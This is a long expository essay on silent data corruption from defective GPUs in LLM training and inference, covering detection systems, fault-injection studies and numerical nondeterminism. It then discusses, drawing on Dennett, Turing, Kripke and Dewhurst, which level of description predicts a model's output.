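Comparing the two halves takes fewer than 100 training steps, and the job can resume within an hour. Finding the individual GPU takes less than another hour. By the time of the paper, SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs.

SDCHunter compares only a few hashes at first because more detailed checks are slow. Checking only where GPUs exchange data added 4.3 percent to the running time, while checking after every kernel added 684 percent.

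Detailed checks can also hide the fault. When Zheng and colleagues recorded intermediate results heavily on two defective GPUs, the error rates fell. They think the extra work changed the timing inside the chip. Errors not seen in the original run also appeared. Debugging tools had affected Anthropic's compiler fault too, though probably by changing the compiled code. To record results, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly made the GPUs wait for each other, and four of their 20 production bugs, most of them in software, stopped appearing.

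This is a problem for step 6, which hashes every intermediate result. Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter still identified the correct GPU in every real case. It also found all the confirmed defective GPUs, but that result gives little information about faults that nobody has confirmed. It caught 91 percent of the artificial errors they inserted.

### Checks during normal training

SDCHunter starts only after something has visibly gone wrong. AEGIS detected 18 incidents, only three of which caused visible training failures. It found the other 15 by checking calculations during training.

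One check on matrix multiplication compares row sums computed in two ways. If *A* and *B* are matrices and **1** is a column of ones, then (*AB*)**1** = *A*(*B***1**). The left side multiplies the matrices and adds up each row of the result. The right side adds up each row of *B*, then multiplies *A* by those sums, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again. For example, if *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with row sums of 41 and 93. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by these gives the same results: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty circuit turned the 22 into 30, the first row of the product would add up to 49 instead of 41, and the check would detect the error.

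Rounding on a GPU makes the two sides differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, and with BF16 outputs these differences were large enough to hide many real errors. AEGIS therefore adds up the rows from the FP32 running totals inside the kernel, before the chip rounds them to BF16. In tests with artificial errors, the BF16 version detected errors as reliably only when they were about 10,000 times as large. Before counting a suspicious difference as a fault, AEGIS repeats the calculation and compares the results bit by bit while the GPU is waiting for data.

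Another check uses work that training already repeats. To save memory, the software discards many intermediate results and computes them again later. With deterministic training, the two versions should be bitwise identical, so AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents. The matrix check and a similar one for attention, together with related warnings, found the other six. They found fewer partly because AEGIS ran these slower checks on only a sample of the calculations. The whole system added 0.86 percent overhead to training.

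AEGIS can miss faults. Other tests found one more defective GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not check. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that there may be others.

### Why the detection figures differ

Zheng and colleagues report that standard tests miss more than 60 percent of defective GPUs. A set of hardware diagnostics caught 30 percent, a stress test called GPU-Burn caught 20 percent, and a program that searches for inputs likely to expose errors caught 37.5 percent. Lei and colleagues, however, cite a recall (the share of defective devices that a test catches) of about 70 percent for NVIDIA's diagnostic suite, EUD.

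The 70 percent figure comes from Wan and colleagues, who do not say how many GPUs it covers or how they identified the ones that EUD missed. When Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostics on eight machines known to be faulty, the tests caught two. If the tests had a 70 percent chance of catching each such machine, they would catch two or fewer out of eight about 1 percent of the time.

They attribute the gap mainly to earlier screening. ByteDance tests every GPU before it enters the training cluster, so any defective GPUs in the cluster have already passed those tests. Suppose 100 GPUs are defective and the diagnostics catch 70 of them before deployment. Running the same diagnostics on the remaining 30 will catch few or none, even though recall on the original 100 was 70 percent. In an extreme example, Zhou and colleagues report 21 machines with silent data corruption, all of which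 had passed the vendor's health checks.

Screening also helps to explain a difference in how often the faults occur. Lei and colleagues found only intermittent faults, which did not appear on every run of the same program. Zheng and colleagues replayed the workload that had exposed each faulty GPU. Some GPUs made an error on every replay, and others in only 0.000001 percent of replays. A GPU that fails every time is easier to catch before deployment, at least if the tests include the kernel and inputs that trigger the fault.

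AEGIS is also better suited to finding intermittent faults than consistent ones. It compares two runs of a calculation, apparently on the same GPU. If that GPU made the same mistake both times, the results would match and AEGIS would not confirm an error. Its separate warning system, which compares each GPU with others doing the same work, could still detect one.

The lowest rate, 0.000001 percent, is one replay in 100 million. If each replay were a full training step lasting one second, 100 million replays would take more than three years. The replays must therefore have covered much shorter calculations, perhaps a single kernel, so the rate is not a share of training steps.

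All these papers draw on ByteDance's clusters, but none reports how many of its defective GPUs also appear in the others. Some GPUs may be counted more than once, so the totals can't simply be added together.

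## What wrong arithmetic does to a model in training and to its answers

ByteDance's engineers remove a defective GPU as soon as they find it, so they rarely see how it would have affected the finished model. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on 15 nodes (servers with several accelerators each) that had failed a cloud platform's tests for silent data corruption, and trained the same models on healthy nodes. The platform was presumably Amazon's, since three of the four authors work there. Some of the faulty nodes had passed the tests at first and failed only after being used in training.

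### Comparing faulty and healthy nodes

As in ByteDance's replays, the healthy nodes first had to produce identical results. Ma and colleagues used XLA, the compiler involved in Anthropic's top-k fault, to fix the order of every instruction, and confirmed that the results from all the healthy nodes then matched.

A wrong number in one layer changes the inputs of every later layer, which makes it hard to tell where new errors arise. In the first experiment, a faulty node and a healthy node therefore trained in lockstep. After each attention or feed-forward operation (the two main parts of a layer), the software compared the outputs and overwrote the faulty node's numbers with the healthy node's, so that each operation started from correct inputs.

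In the second experiment, the faulty node ran a whole training step alone. The software then compared the gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each weight, and restored the healthy node's weights before the next step. In the third experiment, nothing corrected the faulty node.

Twelve of the 15 nodes made errors in the first experiment, at very different rates. On Node 11, an average of 2.9 percent of the numbers from attention in the forward pass were wrong. Node 15 made no errors in the forward pass and got about 7 numbers in 10¹⁵ wrong in one part of the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The errors tended to come in bursts, with long error-free stretches between them.

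The largest errors were in one backward operation on Node 9, where the wrong numbers differed from the correct ones by an average of almost 10 trillion times the correct value. Yet in the second experiment, that node's gradient was never off by more than 1.7 percent of its length, and no node's by more than 5.1 percent, possibly because a relative error can be enormous when the correct number is close to zero. The lockstep method put less load on the chips, which seems to have made errors rarer. Node 14, for example, made errors only occasionally in the first experiment but at every step in the second.

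### Final weights and fine-tuned models

In the third experiment, Ma and colleagues trained a model with about 8 billion parameters from scratch for 2,500 steps. The loss on every faulty node was almost identical to the loss on the healthy node, but the weights drifted away from the healthy node's weights. Node 13's weights matched the healthy node's exactly until about step 450, then diverged quickly.

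Most nodes drifted at similar rates, although some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error only pushes training onto a different path, and that the steepness of the loss surface then drives the drift. If so, adding numbers in a different order should have a similar effect. ByteDance's comparison is consistent with this, since doubling the number of healthy GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did. Ma and colleagues also write that the models converge to different optima, but 2,500 steps of a schedule designed for 100,000 are too few to show where a run will end.

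They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six multiple-choice tests, once per test on each faulty node. In 28 of the 90 runs, the model answered every question the same way as the model fine-tuned on the healthy node. In another 60 runs, some answers changed but accuracy stayed similar. In the remaining two runs, both on Node 6, accuracy fell to zero.

The table leaves out those two runs. For comparison, it includes a model fine-tuned on a healthy node with the training data in a different random order. All figures are percentages.

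| Test | Accuracy, healthy node | Accuracy, faulty nodes | Answers changed by a new data order | Most answers changed on a faulty node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CosmosQA | 90.8 | 89.7 to 90.8 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| MathQA | 37.2 | 34.5 to 38.6 | 56.8 | 42.2 |
| ScienceQA | 84.2 | 84.2 to 88.3 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| OpenbookQA | 83.8 | 83.4 to 87.1 | 18.7 | 17.4 |
| BoolQ | 90.1 | 89.9 to 90.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
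| RACE | 87.5 | 87.1 to 88.1 | 10.0 | 7.0 |

Ma and colleagues state that faulty hardware changed no more answers than a new data order did. This is true for five of the tests, but on ScienceQA six of the faulty nodes changed more answers than the new data order did.

The model fine-tuned on Node 6 failed on CosmosQA because its loss spiked near the end of training. On Nodes 4 and 7, the loss spiked earlier and training recovered. The failed model had probably stopped naming any of the options, since random guessing would get some multiple-choice questions right. The number of errors was a poor guide to the damage. In the first experiment, Node 6's error rate in forward attention was about 17 million times lower than Node 11's, yet the models fine-tuned on Node 11 all did well.

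### Unstable training and larger models

Three of the four authors later repeated the comparison with 12 faulty nodes and different training settings. When the learning rate, which scales each weight update, was 0.0005, the worst faulty node finished with a loss only 0.17 percent above the healthy node's. At ten times that rate, the healthy node reached a lower loss than before, but five faulty nodes did significantly worse than the healthy one, and training diverged on one.

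The stage of training mattered too. When training started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000 and kept the high learning rate, the worst faulty node finished only 0.05 percent behind. Errors apparently did most of their harm early, while the learning rate was still rising. But later training was not always safe. Five faulty nodes finished more than 0.5 percent behind when training started from a different checkpoint with another optimizer setting, even though training on the healthy node was smooth.

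Model size also mattered. One faulty node trained the default model without errors and trained a wider model about as well as the healthy node did. An even wider model produced NaN ("not a number"), the value that marks undefined results such as infinity minus infinity. NaN spreads because any sum that includes it is also NaN. Skipping the affected steps did not stop the run from diverging after about 1,500 steps. Wider models may load a chip more heavily and trigger faulty circuits that smaller models leave idle.

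### Why exponent bits matter most

The effect of a flipped bit depends mainly on its position in the number. BF16 stores 0.2 as about 0.2002, or 1.6016 × 2⁻³. Flipping one of its 16 bits has these effects:

| Bit flipped | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.1992 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.1377 |
| Sign bit | −0.2002 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.4004 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
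| Highest exponent bit | 6.8 × 10³⁷ |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule for how flipping a bit in the exponent changes a number. If the exponent's bits are numbered from 0 at the low end, flipping bit *j* multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ when the bit was 0, and divides it by the same factor when the bit was 1. The highest bit is bit 7, so its factor is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. That bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, which includes most of the numbers in a model, so flipping it usually makes a small number enormous. If the number was between 1 and 2, the result is infinity or NaN.

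Flipping the lowest fraction bit of 0.2 in BF16 changes it by about 0.001. If the number is one term in a sum that adds up to about 20, the error nearly always disappears when the chip rounds the total, because neighboring BF16 numbers near 20 are 0.125 apart. Engineers call an error masked when it does not change the final result.

Gradients are often much smaller than 0.2, and more of their exponent bits are 0. Flipping exponent bit 4 multiplies a gradient of 10⁻⁶ by 65,536, whereas the same flip divides 0.2 by 65,536. Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by a power of two during training, which makes the gradients larger so that more flips shrink them.

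### Injected faults in training

Researchers who cannot get defective chips can deliberately make a healthy chip miscalculate. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped a chosen bit in one input of a matrix instruction and restored it right after, so that only that calculation was wrong. They trained a 60-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps and did this in an average of one step out of ten.

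Flips in the sign bit, the fraction bits and the three lowest exponent bits did not measurably raise the final loss. Flips in the next two exponent bits raised it, and flips in the top three produced NaN.

Errors in the forward pass mostly caused brief spikes, while errors in the backward pass did lasting harm because that pass computes the gradients the optimizer uses to change the weights. The length of the gradient, normally about 2, rose as high as 10¹⁹ and sometimes to infinity. Developers usually guard against large gradients by clipping, which scales any gradient longer than a set limit down to that limit.

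If the clipping limit is 1 and an error gives the gradient a length of 10¹⁹, clipping multiplies the correct part of the gradient by 10⁻¹⁹, so the update consists almost entirely of the error. If the length is infinite, the multiplier is zero and the step's gradient is lost. In a large job, that would waste one step of work by thousands of GPUs. Clipping still helped, since in one run without it the optimizer's running average of squared gradients became infinite and training stopped making progress.

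The final loss also depended on how often errors occurred. For one backward kernel, errors at every step gave a final loss of 7.38, compared with 4.77 for errors at one step in ten and 4.33 at one in a hundred. At one in a thousand, or about one faulty step in the whole run, the loss was 4.30, the same as without errors. In a separate test with 10,000 steps and models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, each injected fault set training back by roughly 30 to 40 steps. Repeating any step with a suspicious weight update brought the loss back to normal.

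Xia and colleagues found that some errors in the forward pass also have lasting effects. They flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers at 1 percent of the training steps. Errors in the attention values and the feed-forward layers caused large jumps in the loss that later faded. Errors in the queries and keys caused smaller jumps but the largest differences at the end of training. Queries and keys only set the attention weights, so an error there can misdirect attention without producing an unusually large number that later checks could detect.

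The two studies' findings differ partly because Xia and colleagues corrupted so many numbers at once, and partly because they compared faults with a smaller normal variation. The final loss of their fault-free runs varied by less than 0.0005, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues used a variation of 0.006 between random seeds.

Real defects do not flip bits at random, so Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, simulated the circuits of NVIDIA's H100 with one signal stuck at 0 or 1. A fault in a tensor core corrupted small patches of a matrix, always in the same bit position, while a fault in a cache corrupted a whole row. They collected more than 6,000 error patterns and used them to inject errors in 7,664 training runs. The models tolerated infrequent errors, but faults in certain circuits, and certain number formats, could make training diverge even at moderate error rates.

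These patterns leave out some features of real faults. Real errors come in bursts and depend on the load and the input values, whereas researchers choose when to inject an error. Altenbernd and colleagues also injected faults only into matrix multiplication, at rates they say are higher than those in real training systems. When Ma and colleagues tried a row-sum check similar to the one in AEGIS, it often flagged errors on only one faulty node. They suggest many of the faults lay outside matrix multiplication, but the errors may also have been too small to detect, or the check may have reduced the load and made them rarer. Injection is therefore better evidence of what a particular error does than of how often a real chip would make it.

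### Injected faults in answers

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, studied temporary faults that occur while a model is answering. In six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters, they flipped one bit in one input of a randomly chosen GPU instruction. On average, 21.7 percent of the runs with a single flip either crashed or gave a different output.

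Most of these were crashes, usually because the flip produced an invalid memory address or register number. In a separate set of 3,000 runs per model, Chai and colleagues found 200 cases where the program finished normally but its output changed. If 200 is the total for all six models, that is about 1.1 percent of the runs. Their results for individual bits support this reading. Flips in the lower bits silently changed the output in less than 1 percent of runs, while flips in the highest exponent bit did so in up to 24 percent. In one case, such a flip turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷, as in the table above.

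With eight flips, 85.6 percent of the runs went wrong. If each flip independently had a 21.7 percent chance of making a run go wrong, the expected share would be 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9 percent, so the flips seem to have acted almost independently.

The location of an error also affected whether it changed the model's answer. The rate of wrong answers was usually below 2 percent when the error changed the output of a normalization layer. It exceeded 18 percent in one model when the error was in the final layer, which computes the token scores, probably because no later layers can reduce the error's effect. Even there, most errors did not change the answer, probably because the top token's score is usually well above the next highest, as Cooper and colleagues found.

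Larger models generally went wrong less often than smaller ones of the same family, but Altenbernd and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sun and colleagues in which larger models were no more resilient. Chai and colleagues also injected temporary faults, whereas a defective GPU can repeat its error throughout a long answer.

A crash is the easiest failure for a reader to recognize. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), which simulates flipped bits in a model's stored parameters, lists incoherent text, drifting meaning and abrupt failure as possible effects. A fluent but wrong answer is harder to notice, and a reader who did notice it would probably take it for an ordinary mistake by the model. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes how the error from a single flipped bit can spread through a model's calculations and change its prediction, which could lead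 a scientist to a wrong conclusion.

### A training collapse without defective hardware

In 2025, Thinking Machines reported a training failure that occurred without any defect. It happened in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For speed, developers often use one program, the sampler, to write the answers and another, the trainer, to update the weights. Both use the same weights, but because of rounding they can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token.

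The simplest update formula assumes that the trainer's version of the model wrote the answers. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 50 percent and the trainer computes 52 percent. The token then appears slightly less often in the answers than it would if the trainer's version had written them. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying the token's contribution by 0.52 / 0.50, or 1.04.

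When Thinking Machines trained a model without this correction, the reward collapsed partway through. Training was stable with the correction, and also without it when batch-invariant kernels made the sampler and trainer bitwise identical, because every ratio was then exactly 1. This small comparison shows that numerical variation can destabilize training, but not how often. An engineer who saw only the collapse could easily have suspected a defective GPU, as ByteDance's engineers did after their loss spikes.

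### Errors preserved in the weights

A temporary fault during inference affects the answer in progress, and running the prompt again normally gives the correct result. In training, the optimizer uses the wrong number to update the weights, and every later step starts from those weights. The saved model keeps the effect even if the chip never makes that error again or the operator scraps the chip.

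Before Node 6 fine-tuned its CosmosQA model, nobody could have predicted the final weights without knowing when and how the node's circuits would fail. After the run, those weights contained everything about the fault that could affect later answers. Anyone who loaded them onto a healthy machine could calculate the model's token scores, and so predict its failure on the test, without knowing that any hardware had been defective. The order of additions would still decide near-ties between tokens, as it does for any model.

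Explaining why the weights have these values still requires knowing about the fault. The fault also matters to anyone trying to reproduce the model, because the same code, data and random seed on a healthy node would produce the version that scored 90.8 percent.

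## Which description predicts the output in each case

In most of these cases, nobody could have predicted the output from the model's goals or its mathematical function. A complete physical description of the machine would have been enough. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, writes that physical-stance predictions trump design-stance predictions, which in turn trump intentional-stance ones. Physical-stance predictions usually take an unbearable amount of calculation, though, and the result is hard to apply to any other object. The thesis that only a physical description could have predicted the output is false for any case where someone could also have predicted it from a description of the design.

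### Batch size as a missing input

Nothing was broken in the Feynman experiment. Someone who knew the kernels' code, the batch sizes, and the chip's rules for adding and rounding could have calculated which 8 of the 1,000 requests would get "New York City".

Different cards of the same GPU model gave matching results in Cankaya's tests, although no two cards are physically identical. A physical description would therefore include many differences that don't affect the sum.

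Users can't do this calculation because they don't know the batch sizes. Turing (1950) describes a similar kind of ignorance in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. Outsiders couldn't predict the replies because they lacked the program, which a patient person could have used to work out any reply on paper. Measuring the computer's voltages would have been a very indirect way to make up for not having the program.

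### Load, chip type and timing

A defender of the thesis can answer that the missing information is physical. No description of a model includes how many people will be using it at a given time, which type of GPU a request will reach, or when the chip will finish its previous step. Thinking Machines notes that even its short matrix test may give a different value on another GPU or PyTorch version. If the output depends on facts like these, even a perfect description of the model is not enough to predict it.

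This is a good argument against predicting the output from the model alone, but the design stance doesn't require that. A chess program's rules don't include the opponent's next move either. In Dennett's 1971 account, someone who takes the design stance works out the computer's reply once they know the move, and they don't need physics just because the opponent is hard to predict.

Batch size plays the same role as the move. The kernel receives it as a whole number, and a batch of ten leads to the same grouping whether ten people wrote at once or a slow network held some of their requests back. A predictor who knows the number doesn't also need to know its physical causes.

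Chip type is a fact about design too. NVIDIA built a particular order of addition into the tensor cores of every H100, and that order is part of the chip's design even though NVIDIA hasn't published it.

Timing is a harder case. A server usually starts its next step when the chip finishes the last one, so a request that arrives a millisecond late may miss a batch. Clock speed and temperature affect how long a step takes, and therefore which requests run together. Predicting tomorrow morning's answer without a record of the batches would require knowing these physical details, even if the hardware works perfectly. In practice, traffic statistics would be more useful. They reflect when people start work and what they want from the model, so using them is closer to taking the intentional stance toward the users, and they give only a probability for each answer.

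With atomic adds, timing directly determines the order of the additions. A server can record a batch size as one number, but recording the order in which thousands of partial sums arrive would take far more resources. The design still rules out almost every total, because it defines the result for each possible order. A person with the code can therefore list the possible totals, and the physical state only determines which one appears. For example, the sum 1230 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 in three-digit arithmetic is always 1230, 1240 or 1250.

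A defective adder might return 5330. Someone who knew every batch size, chip type and arrival time still wouldn't expect that number, because the design never allows it. A reasonable way to sort the cases is by whether the design defines what the machine does for each value of the missing fact. If so, the predictor lacks an input. Otherwise, as with a worn circuit, the predictor needs the physical state of the particular chip.

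By this standard, the thesis is false for batch dependence and partly true for atomic adds. For atomic adds, the code limits the result to a few possibilities, and we need the physical timing, or a record of it, to predict which one occurs.

### A chip that obeys the wrong instructions

Turing answered the claim that machines cannot make mistakes by distinguishing errors of functioning, which come from mechanical or electrical faults, from errors of conclusion. He wrote that philosophers tend to ignore errors of functioning because they discuss abstract machines, which are "mathematical fictions rather than physical objects" and by definition cannot break down.

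An error of conclusion requires somebody to attach a meaning to the output. A machine whose parts all work correctly could print "0 = 1" repeatedly, and this would be an error only because people read the symbols as an equation. Turing also mentions a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction and is occasionally wrong. A language model that gives a false birthplace on working hardware makes an error of conclusion.

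Anthropic's top-k fault is hard to classify. The operation departed from its design by sometimes leaving out the most probable token, but as far as anyone knows, no mechanical or electrical fault caused this. That makes it an error of conclusion, because people read the output as a list of the most probable tokens when it wasn't one. A model that has learned a wrong date also makes an error of conclusion, though an engineer would look for the cause of that mistake in a completely different place.

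*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) offers a finer division, following a program from its specification through the choice of a function, the algorithm and the code to the physical machine. Operational malfunctions arise at the physical stage, while errors at earlier stages are design errors, for which a person is responsible. In the paper's example, a C program that calculates factorials, the physical machine comes directly after the C code. The top-k fault probably arose between those two stages, when the compiler produced the TPU's instructions. If we add compilation as a stage, the fault counts as a design error, though nobody could have seen it by reading Anthropic's source code.

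Floridi and colleagues also argue that an individual copy of a program cannot malfunction as a worn screwdriver can, because any fault in the copy is a fault in the program itself, and so in its design. This makes software faults easier to predict from one machine to the next. Every TPU that runs the same machine code on the same batch should lose the same token. A worn circuit is a fault in a single chip, so its errors don't help predict what other chips will do.

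### The dispute about miscomputation

Philosophers use the word "miscomputation" for cases in which a machine is computing but does it incorrectly. Gualtiero Piccinini thinks any good theory of physical computation must explain how this can happen. His list of miscomputations includes departures from the designer's intentions, from the blueprint and from what the manufacturer built, as well as mistakes in programming and in use. Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero accept that design errors lead to wrong results, but hold that a computing system itself can make only errors of functioning, which in their view include some software errors.

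Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, reviews both accounts and rejects every item on Piccinini's list. He argues that a machine with a bad program still executes that program correctly, and that the mistake is the programmer's. On this view the TPUs computed correctly and the compiler's programmers made the error. Piccinini could call the same event a miscomputation due to incorrect programming. The choice of name doesn't affect prediction, because the TPU executed its instructions either way. Someone with the machine code and the batch size could have worked out which token would go missing, so the thesis is false here too. The physical stance would have given the same answer with far more work.

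Dewhurst's argument about broken hardware reverses his own view of 2014. An AND gate is a circuit that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If its sensitivity to voltage drifts, it may begin to output 1 when either input is 1, as an OR gate does. Dewhurst points out that a gate follows a rule only in the sense that its structure makes it respond in a certain way. Because this gate's structure has changed, he argues, it now correctly follows the rule for OR. He therefore denies that it is miscomputing, even though it is broken.

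An engineer could likewise replace AND with OR on the circuit diagram for such a gate, then return to the design stance and predict every later output. A permanent, regular fault therefore calls for the physical stance only until somebody works out the new rule.

The defective GPU that Lei and colleagues ran about 920,000 times fits the argument less well. Given the same inputs, it nearly always produced the right number but occasionally produced one of three wrong ones. No rule that takes only those inputs can describe this behavior. Adding the exact voltages and signal timings to the inputs would make the rule describe the electronics as well as the digits. On Piccinini's account, which Dewhurst takes as his starting point, a component must have a sufficiently stable causal structure to compute at all. A chip that errs so rarely seems stable enough, so it is natural to say that it sometimes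 computes wrongly. Dewhurst could reply that it briefly stops computing whenever it errs, but that is hard to reconcile with the program continuing to run without interruption.

### Predicting, explaining and finding a fault

A more detailed account of the design won't help predict the output during an intermittent fault like this, because the chip isn't working as designed. Dennett said in 1971 that people generally reserve the physical stance for this sort of case, and here the thesis is true in principle.

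ByteDance's engineers know a probable cause of the errors, which operations and input values trigger them, and how often they occur. They have not predicted the next wrong number from the physical state of a circuit. The error rate is enough for some predictions. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, a GPU got every 64-bit matrix product wrong and took about 50 times as long as normal, while another made errors less than 1 percent of the time. An engineer can safely predict that the first GPU's next product will be wrong, but not what the wrong value will be.

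Such a bet is based on the chip's past behavior, without any calculation from the laws of electricity. It still seems fair to call it a rough use of the physical stance, since Dennett's cook also knows, without calculating anything, what happens to a pot left on the burner.

Dennett's 1991 paper uses John Conway's Game of Life as an example in which the physical stance works perfectly. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three "on" neighbors turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off. Anyone who can see the grid can apply this rule to predict the next state without error.

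Some groups of cells behave like objects. A "glider" moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks and repair itself. Predicting what will happen in terms of gliders and eaters is much quicker than working cell by cell, but the predictions can fail if something gets in the way, such as a stray bit of debris that breaks an eater. Someone could build a chess-playing computer out of such parts on a grid of around 10¹³ cells, and debris might break that too. Predicting the computer's next move would then require working cell by cell.

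A defective GPU resembles the broken chess computer, except that the physical state that would predict the error is hidden from the usual monitoring, whereas the grid was visible. That state is also enormous, and Zheng and colleagues found that trying to observe the calculation more closely may change how often the errors occur.

The engineers still found the defective GPUs, because finding a fault is a different task from predicting its effects. To diagnose the fault by replay, they needed to know only that two working chips should agree in every bit, not how the circuit had failed. That expectation is a prediction from the design stance, and when it failed, the engineers knew where to look.

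Explaining the errors is a third task, and it does require physics. The GPU vendor's account of repeated electrical stress and drifting resistance explains why an old chip might begin to make mistakes, but nobody can use it to predict the next one.

A description can be sufficient to predict an output without being the one engineers use to find out what went wrong. With the top-k fault, the machine code was enough to predict the lost token, but Anthropic's engineers worked backwards from bad answers instead.

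### What the machine was meant to compute

Suppose someone knew the complete state of a defective adder and calculated that it would return 5330 for 1230 + 4. They would have predicted the number, but nothing in the physics would show that it was a mistake.

Saul Kripke made the general point in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which Dewhurst cites as raising related concerns. Kripke invented a function called "quus", which equals the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. If a person has only ever added numbers below 57, all their past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. Kripke asked what makes it true that the person meant addition.

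Kripke argued that a machine's physical makeup doesn't settle which function it computes, even though its gears or circuits seem to embody one in particular, because real machines are finite and can break. What a machine is physically disposed to do includes what it will do after a wire melts or a gear slips. A machine that returns 5330 for 1230 + 4 is faulty if its designers wanted an adder, but works correctly if they wanted some other function with that value. Its physical dispositions are the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from outside the machine, in what its designers intended.

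Dennett makes a similar point in a footnote to his 1991 paper. Two people may agree exactly on what a device will do and still interpret it as two different Turing machines, which are idealized mathematical computers. Under each interpretation the device occasionally makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett thinks the question of which machine it really is has no answer.

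There is usually a workable way to determine the correct result of a GPU operation. The IEEE standard defines it for ordinary FP32 addition, and outside engineers rely on agreement between chips for the undocumented tensor cores.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that comparing copies of a calculation would not reveal an error if every copy went wrong in the same way. They consider this unlikely, since defective GPUs are rare and fail independently, but if it happened, the engineers would have to turn to machines known to be good and to the vendor's diagnostics. The idea that every copy could be wrong makes sense only if "correct" means something more than "what most of the chips do".

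So even where the thesis is true, it covers only what the chip will produce. Predicting that the result will be an error also requires knowing the design. The philosopher Chris Tucker distinguishes a mechanism's actual function, what it does, from its proper function, what it is supposed to do. A physical description can give the actual function, but the concept of a malfunction requires both.

### Patterns that survive noise

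How much detail a prediction needs also depends on what one wants to predict. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are different tokens, but they are nearly the same answer to the question of where Feynman was born.

Dennett's *Real Patterns* gives a way to make this precise. By its criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. Dennett's example is a set of printed rectangles, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, a program drew ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which produced five black bars across the rectangle. It then changed some of the dots at random. Sending an exact copy of a rectangle dot by dot takes 900 bits. If few dots have changed, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes far fewer.

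The Feynman answers pass this test at the point where they first split. Listing the birthplace given in each of the 1,000 answers takes 1,000 bits, one per answer. The rule "always Queens" has eight exceptions, and ten bits are enough to give the position of each. The exceptions therefore take 80 bits, and the rule itself takes a few more.

An engineer replaying a calculation wants to know exactly where each exception occurs. An evaluator may want only the exception rate, and someone reading about Feynman can ignore the exceptions.

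Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and plans for some losses. Brown has found some order in what Jones takes for noise, so he loses less often but has to work much harder. Both can get rich, and Dennett regards both patterns as real.

On a server, Jones could bet on "Queens" every time and lose 8 bets in 1,000. Brown would win those eight as well by obtaining the batch sizes and working through the kernels. If they had to bet on the entire text of an answer, Jones would do badly, since the most common text appeared only 78 times. He could do better with a less specific bet, such as "The answer will give a correct birthplace", which would have won all 1,000 times. He could have predicted this from the intentional stance without knowing anything about kernels.

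Changing one token in a text can affect everything after it, unlike changing one dot in a rectangle of dots, because the token is part of the input to every later step. The content usually survives such a change, as it did on most problems in the load test by Xin and colleagues. On the harder AIME problems, small numerical differences changed one model's score by up to 5 problems out of 30. Someone taking the intentional stance could say that this model solves about half of such problems, but to say which ones it would solve on a given GPU, they would need to know the order of the additions.

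For many purposes, it is enough to know how probable each output is. Turing granted that a digital computer could not predict the exact output of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. But if asked for the value of π, the digital computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, giving 3.14 a probability of 0.55 and the others less. A questioner would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, an evaluator who knows a model's average score and its spread can describe the model's results well without predicting any one of them.

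The same holds for errors in training. Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the tensor values in a training run, by 1 percent in one test and 10 percent in another. At first the loss differed by less than 5 percent from that of an unmodified run, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. Someone could therefore have predicted the general course of the loss quite well, even though a prediction of every number would have failed at the first altered value.

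Dennett thinks the choice between a simple pattern and a more detailed description depends partly on how dangerous the errors are. Eight exceptions in 1,000 are harmless when they concern the name of a borough, but they would not be if a hospital used the model to calculate doses. A physical description predicts more of the noise, but few people will find it worth using if it is hardly shorter than a complete list of the data. This applies well to a defective GPU, because recording what the chip does is much easier than gathering the information needed to predict it.

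The table gives the least detailed description that would predict the output when each effect is present. "Numbers" means every calculated value, bit for bit. "Answer" means whether the final answer is right, and "conduct" means whether the model's response is fluent, relevant and generally competent.

| Case | Numbers | Exact tokens | Answer | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch size and the Feynman prompt | Program with its order of operations, plus batch sizes | The same | Intentional stance | Intentional stance |
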